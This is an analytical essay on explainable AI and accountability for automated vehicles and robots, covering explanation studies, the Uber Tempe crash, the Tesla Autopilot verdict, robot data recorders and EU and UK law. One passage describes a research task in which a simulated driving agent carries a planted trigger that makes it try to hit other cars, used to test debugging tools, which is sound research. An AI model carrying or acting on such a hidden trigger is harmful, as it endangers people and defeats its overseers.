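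*Explainability in Automated Driving* uses observations in real vehicles to study when people want explanations. The researchers recorded video, took notes and interviewed people after the drive. They propose that explanations should depend on the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. Observing real drives is a good way to discover which moments puzzle people, because a simulator includes only the events its designers thought of. But people may want an explanation most after a surprising manoeuvre, when it is too late to help them prevent an accident. Testing whether an earlier warning works would require an experiment that varies the warning's timing.

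### Pooled results

Single experiments of this kind are often small, and their results vary. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks of all kinds. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this benefit came from the advice, since they did better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

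An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them 52.5% of the time. The true effect may be even smaller, since in studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05 and could be due to chance, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactual explanations. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small effect.

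An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when advice is right and mislead when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results for right and wrong advice separately. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations may have made all advice more persuasive, whether right or wrong.

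A persuasive explanation can look useful if the system is accurate. Taking both changes at face value, the change in the share of good decisions, in percentage points, is

4.7 × a − 2.3 × (1 − a),

where a is the share of advice that is right. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the explanations gain 4.0 points. At 50% they gain 1.2, and at 30% they lose 0.2. An experiment with an accurate system could therefore favour an explanation that is no help in detecting faults.

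The effect can also depend on who reads the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time, but people with experience only 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59.0%. A format chosen for its average effect could therefore be the wrong one for both groups.

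Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason for the disappointing results. They re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That comparison sets a higher standard than Haag's, because the combination has to beat even an accurate system working alone.

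In most of the studies, participants never learned whether their answers were right. When they had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones go with right answers.

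This is plausible, but only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it. Those ten may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. If the idea is right, it matters more for some users than others. A Go player soon finds out who won, while a radiologist may not learn for months whether a patient had cancer. A safety driver can get misleading feedback, as when emergency braking made it look as if the planner had detected the cyclist.

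### What developers use explanations for

Developers can get better feedback than most users because they can change a network and run it again. Zednik pointed out that developers and users have different questions, yet few of these experiments recruited developers. Most of what is known about developers' needs comes from interviews and surveys.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that most organisations that used explanations did so to help their own engineers debug models, not to inform the people the models affected. The engineers mostly used scores for each input's importance, often Shapley values, which SHAP computes. An organisation may therefore use explanations without showing them to the patients or borrowers its models affect.

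For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who worked with machine learning in industry. The interviewees described interpretation as something colleagues do together. An engineer might show a model's behaviour to an expert in the field, and the two would compare it with what each expected. Explanations help to build trust between colleagues as well as in the model. The interviewees' needs included tools that cope with large models, fit into existing software and remain useful once a model is in use. Someone extending a system particularly needs tools that remain useful at that stage, because the network may meet conditions that its original developers never tested.

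Interviews can show what people want and what they believe they are doing, but not whether a tool gives engineers the right answer, because an engineer who misreads a plot may sincerely call it helpful. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, therefore watched 11 data scientists use two tools to look for common problems in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other displays a model that people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

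This is the most worrying of the three results because people misread not only after-the-fact explanations but also a model they could in principle follow. Building interpretable models, as Rudin recommends, would therefore not prevent misreading unless the people who read them were trained. However, the study used tabular data, and the mistakes may be different with heat maps or robot data. None of the three studies concentrates on people who build robots or cars. The best evidence about them is still engineers' accounts of their own work, such as Pomerleau's of ALVINN and Tomov's of Motional's car, but engineers are more likely to write about the faults they managed to find.

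Experiments could test whether a tool meets the needs that developers describe. Davis and colleagues suggest collecting mistakes whose causes are known, such as a hidden object or a lack of training examples, and asking people to name each cause. Half of the people, chosen at random, would also see the tool's explanation. For developers who want a network to generalise, Davis and colleagues suggest showing people how well a network performs on its training data and on two other sets, then asking whether adding one of those sets to the training data would improve the results on the other. The researchers can then train the network with the added set and check people's answers.

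*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) shows how to build a debugging task for driving. The researchers combined two policies into one simulated driver. It drives normally until it is in a certain lane and a certain position relative to another car, then starts trying to hit other cars. Participants have to work out what triggers the change. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the trigger, but this fault, like other planted ones, is probably easier to find than a natural one.

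## Accident investigations and legal duties to explain

Investigators of a real crash start without knowing the cause, unlike researchers who planted a fault for an experiment. Someone has to work out what went wrong and who should be held responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user by providing a manual that describes how the machine will behave. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

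A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers what different kinds of terrain looked like and how hard they were to cross. One day it drives into a hole without a command from the operator to do so, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. In his view, neural networks make the problem worse because people can test them but cannot look up what information they contain or lack. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

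His claim about networks was too strong, since Pomerleau had already found from ALVINN's weights that it relied on the grass. His examples also mostly concern machines that keep learning after they are sold. Many networks do not change after release, so their makers can at least test the version that people will use.

The usual reply to Matthias is that people can answer for a risk without having foreseen the particular harm. A company may be unable to predict which picture its network will get wrong and still know that it will get some wrong. The company decides whether to sell the network, how to test it and who should supervise it. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warnings. In another example, a programmer deliberately makes a cancer-detecting network err towards false alarms. Matthias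 thinks that the programmer is not to blame for those alarms and that society has accepted the risk. But some hospital or health authority must have accepted it on society's behalf, and that body can be asked for its reasons. On this view, a gap in responsibility remains only where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of failure.

Another worry is that the wrong person is held responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one of her cases, news reports blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and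 managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so her cases show that this happens but not how often.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, but never identified her as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's log. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

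| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
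| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted movement from an object's earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along the next lane. The designers had also not given pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough.

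The car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking, without alerting the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

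The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at 43 miles per hour. Uber had capped its braking at 7 m/s² and let the braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour even without the one-second wait. After the crash, Uber let the braking increase by 20 m/s² each second. The same calculation, again without the wait, gives an impact speed of about 23 miles per hour.

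Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. This suggests that the fault could be corrected. But Uber ran the test itself, and it had changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

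The log does not show why the label kept changing. The NTSB said only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The investigators could still explain most of the crash because people had written the rules that discarded the positions and delayed the braking. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, the log would have contained no labels or predicted paths, and the investigators would have had far less evidence. They also depended on Uber for the data and a playback of the sensor recordings.

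### Causes and blame in Tempe

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The report lists as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

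Several of these causes were decisions by people at Uber. They switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's. They reduced the crew from two operators to one. They could review recordings of the operators but rarely did. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered such encounters. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure. The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap.

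The Uber crash fits Elish's account better, and she opens her article with it. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with the victim's family, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator was not merely a scapegoat, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, which Uber should have planned for.

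The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that aviation investigators keep their work separate from assigning blame because staff speak more openly if nobody can use their words to punish them. The drawback is that even an excellent investigation does not hold anyone accountable for what it finds.

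### A jury's view of Autopilot

In 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about a crash involving Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed a woman standing nearby and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

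The jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict and maintained that the driver alone was to blame.

Tesla said it could not find a key set of crash data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, along with signs that the car had sent them to Tesla soon after the crash. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead. They also argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what the system could do.

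Juries do not publish their reasons, so nobody can say which of these points decided the case, but none of them required an explanation of how Autopilot's networks worked. The parties disputed what the car had detected, what it then did, and what Tesla had permitted and promised, and access to the log mattered more to those questions than an explanation of the network.

### A flight recorder for robots

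Uber and Tesla recorded data because their engineers used it for development, but a care robot in somebody's home may record nothing useful. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it "ethical" because they believed that leaving it out would be unethical.

The recorder stores what the robot sensed, what its motors were told to do and what they actually did, each with a date and time. It should also store spoken commands, battery level, network connection and the robot's high-level decisions. When it is full, it overwrites the oldest records. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves.

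*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for data recorders in social robots. The standard has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but that field is optional, as are the fields for sensors and motors. A recorder could therefore comply while storing little that would help an investigator.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried out the idea by staging an accident with volunteers, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. "Paul", a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms, scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept working alone, and a box fell on his face. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and read the recorder's data.

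They explained the second accident with high confidence. All the readings had dropped to zero as Paul fell, so they inferred that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact cut it. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log.

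The recorder's success is less certain than it looks, because a broken recorder would also have produced zeros. Winfield and colleagues noticed this afterwards and recommended a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is on. The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. They wished they had read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but they also warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

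The exoskeleton's recorder took readings once per second, so it would have captured at most six moments of the Tempe sequence and missed much of the relabelling. The mock accident also had a mechanical cause, so it did not test whether a recorder helps when the fault lies in what a network has learned.

Suppose a robot knocks over a jug, and its log contains the camera image, the label "cup" and a command to close the gripper. The log shows that the network mislabelled the jug, and it may rule out a faulty motor, but it does not show whether the network was responding to the jug's handle or to the pattern on the tablecloth.

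Investigators who also have the original image and an exact copy of the network can replace the tablecloth in the image, run the network again and see whether the label changes. The draft standard makes this harder by leaving even the robot's version number optional. Recorders may also store compressed images, which a network could label differently from the originals. Requiring developers to preserve each released version of a network would probably help investigators more than adding another field to the log.

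Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, suggest recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against moral rules. This would work well for rules that people have written down. Charisi and colleagues are more pessimistic about learned systems, because a network may weigh a million features while a readable explanation names only a few. They expect such an explanation to be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". This goes too far, because a short explanation such as "the label changes when the tablecloth is replaced" can be true even though it leaves out most of what the network computes.

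### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE has tried to make transparency something that an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of its standard for autonomous systems. It distinguishes users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, and it rates a system from 0 to 5 for each group. The table gives the levels for robots in two of the groups:

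| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings that can be replayed |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an established format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
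| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

To reach one of the investigators' levels, a robot must also meet all the lower ones. This can give odd results. Uber's car would reach only level 2 if its log was in Uber's own format, even though the car recorded high-level decisions such as predicted paths and Uber could replay the data.

A system complies with the P7001 standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a good manual but no data recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that saying only "compliant with P7001" would mislead people, and they want companies to report the level for each group. They expect designers to choose the levels after assessing the risks.

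Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest for deep networks to meet. The standard defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, which is close to requiring a faithful explanation. But an assessor checks only whether a feature is present, so a robot could pass while giving fluent but wrong answers to every "why" question. Winfield and colleagues say the higher levels need techniques that were not readily usable when they wrote. They also leave open whether a network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand its behaviour.

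IEEE published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a later experiment in which researchers used the standard to design what a service robot tells people. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or safety components of certain products. Four of its provisions bear directly on transparency:

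- Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output. The provider must supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the temptation to over-rely on it, and being able to override or stop it.
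- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

All four mainly concern how people use the system. None obliges anyone to say what a hidden unit does or how a network arrived at a label. The Act comes closest in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare for the authorities. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. A developer, such as Pomerleau before his van reached the bridge, can supply all of this by describing the layers, the training data and the loss, without knowing what the trained network has learned.

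An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, most of the duties will not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves cars to separate legislation on vehicle approval.

Data protection law goes somewhat further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula or algorithm would not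 be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet considered the details a trade secret, it had to give them to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

The word "actually" rules out a plausible story that does not match the system. The ruling does not require an account of a network's internals, however, and the court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Bordt and colleagues favour this kind of counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by running the model again. The ruling covers automated decisions based on personal data, so it would help someone whom an image classifier had wrongly rejected at an identity check, but not someone hurt by a robot.

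The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for injured people to prove that a product was defective, but they show that it probably was, the court must presume the defect, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The directive does not require anyone to explain a network, but a manufacturer who cannot explain one may find the presumption harder to rebut.

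### Rules for automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157, which the EU and many other countries apply, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they would have given the Tempe investigators almost no information about the changing labels.

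Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely settles in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. Each self-driving system that the government authorises must have a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the system issues a valid request. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

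This is a practical answer to Matthias, because Parliament decided who would be responsible for the networks without waiting for anyone to understand or predict them. The law also reduces the danger that Elish describes, since it moves responsibility away from the nearest person while the car is driving itself. It does not ensure that the company can find out why the car went wrong.

### Near misses and sealed cases

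Accident records are much better for establishing what happened and who made the decisions that led to it than for showing how often systems nearly fail. According to Winfield and colleagues, staff in English hospitals report over two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death. That leaves roughly forty less serious incidents to learn from for each serious one. No comparable records exist for robots. A search for "robot" in the US Labor Department's list of industrial accidents since 1984 found only 43 accidents, of which 29 were fatal. Robots surely cause more non-fatal injuries than that, so the list probably omits most of the milder accidents.

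Before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Other vehicles had run into them in 33 of these. In another, an Uber car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. IEEE Spectrum reported in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* that Arizona had not asked self-driving companies for any safety information. The NTSB learned of these incidents only by investigating the death. The list would leave out occasions when the software lost track of a pedestrian but there was no collision because the operator braked in time or the pedestrian stepped back.

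Newer rules do not fill this gap. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, but not near misses. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm they cause. Neither rule would require a report on a case like Motional's, in which the car's emergency brakes hid the planner's failure to account for a cyclist.

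Other cases end in settlements before trial. Uber settled with the victim's family, so no civil court examined the software in public. In 2024 Tesla settled a suit over the death of a driver using Autopilot in California just before the trial, and kept the amount confidential. Companies have most reason to settle when the evidence would embarrass them, so the cases that reach a verdict are unlikely to be typical.
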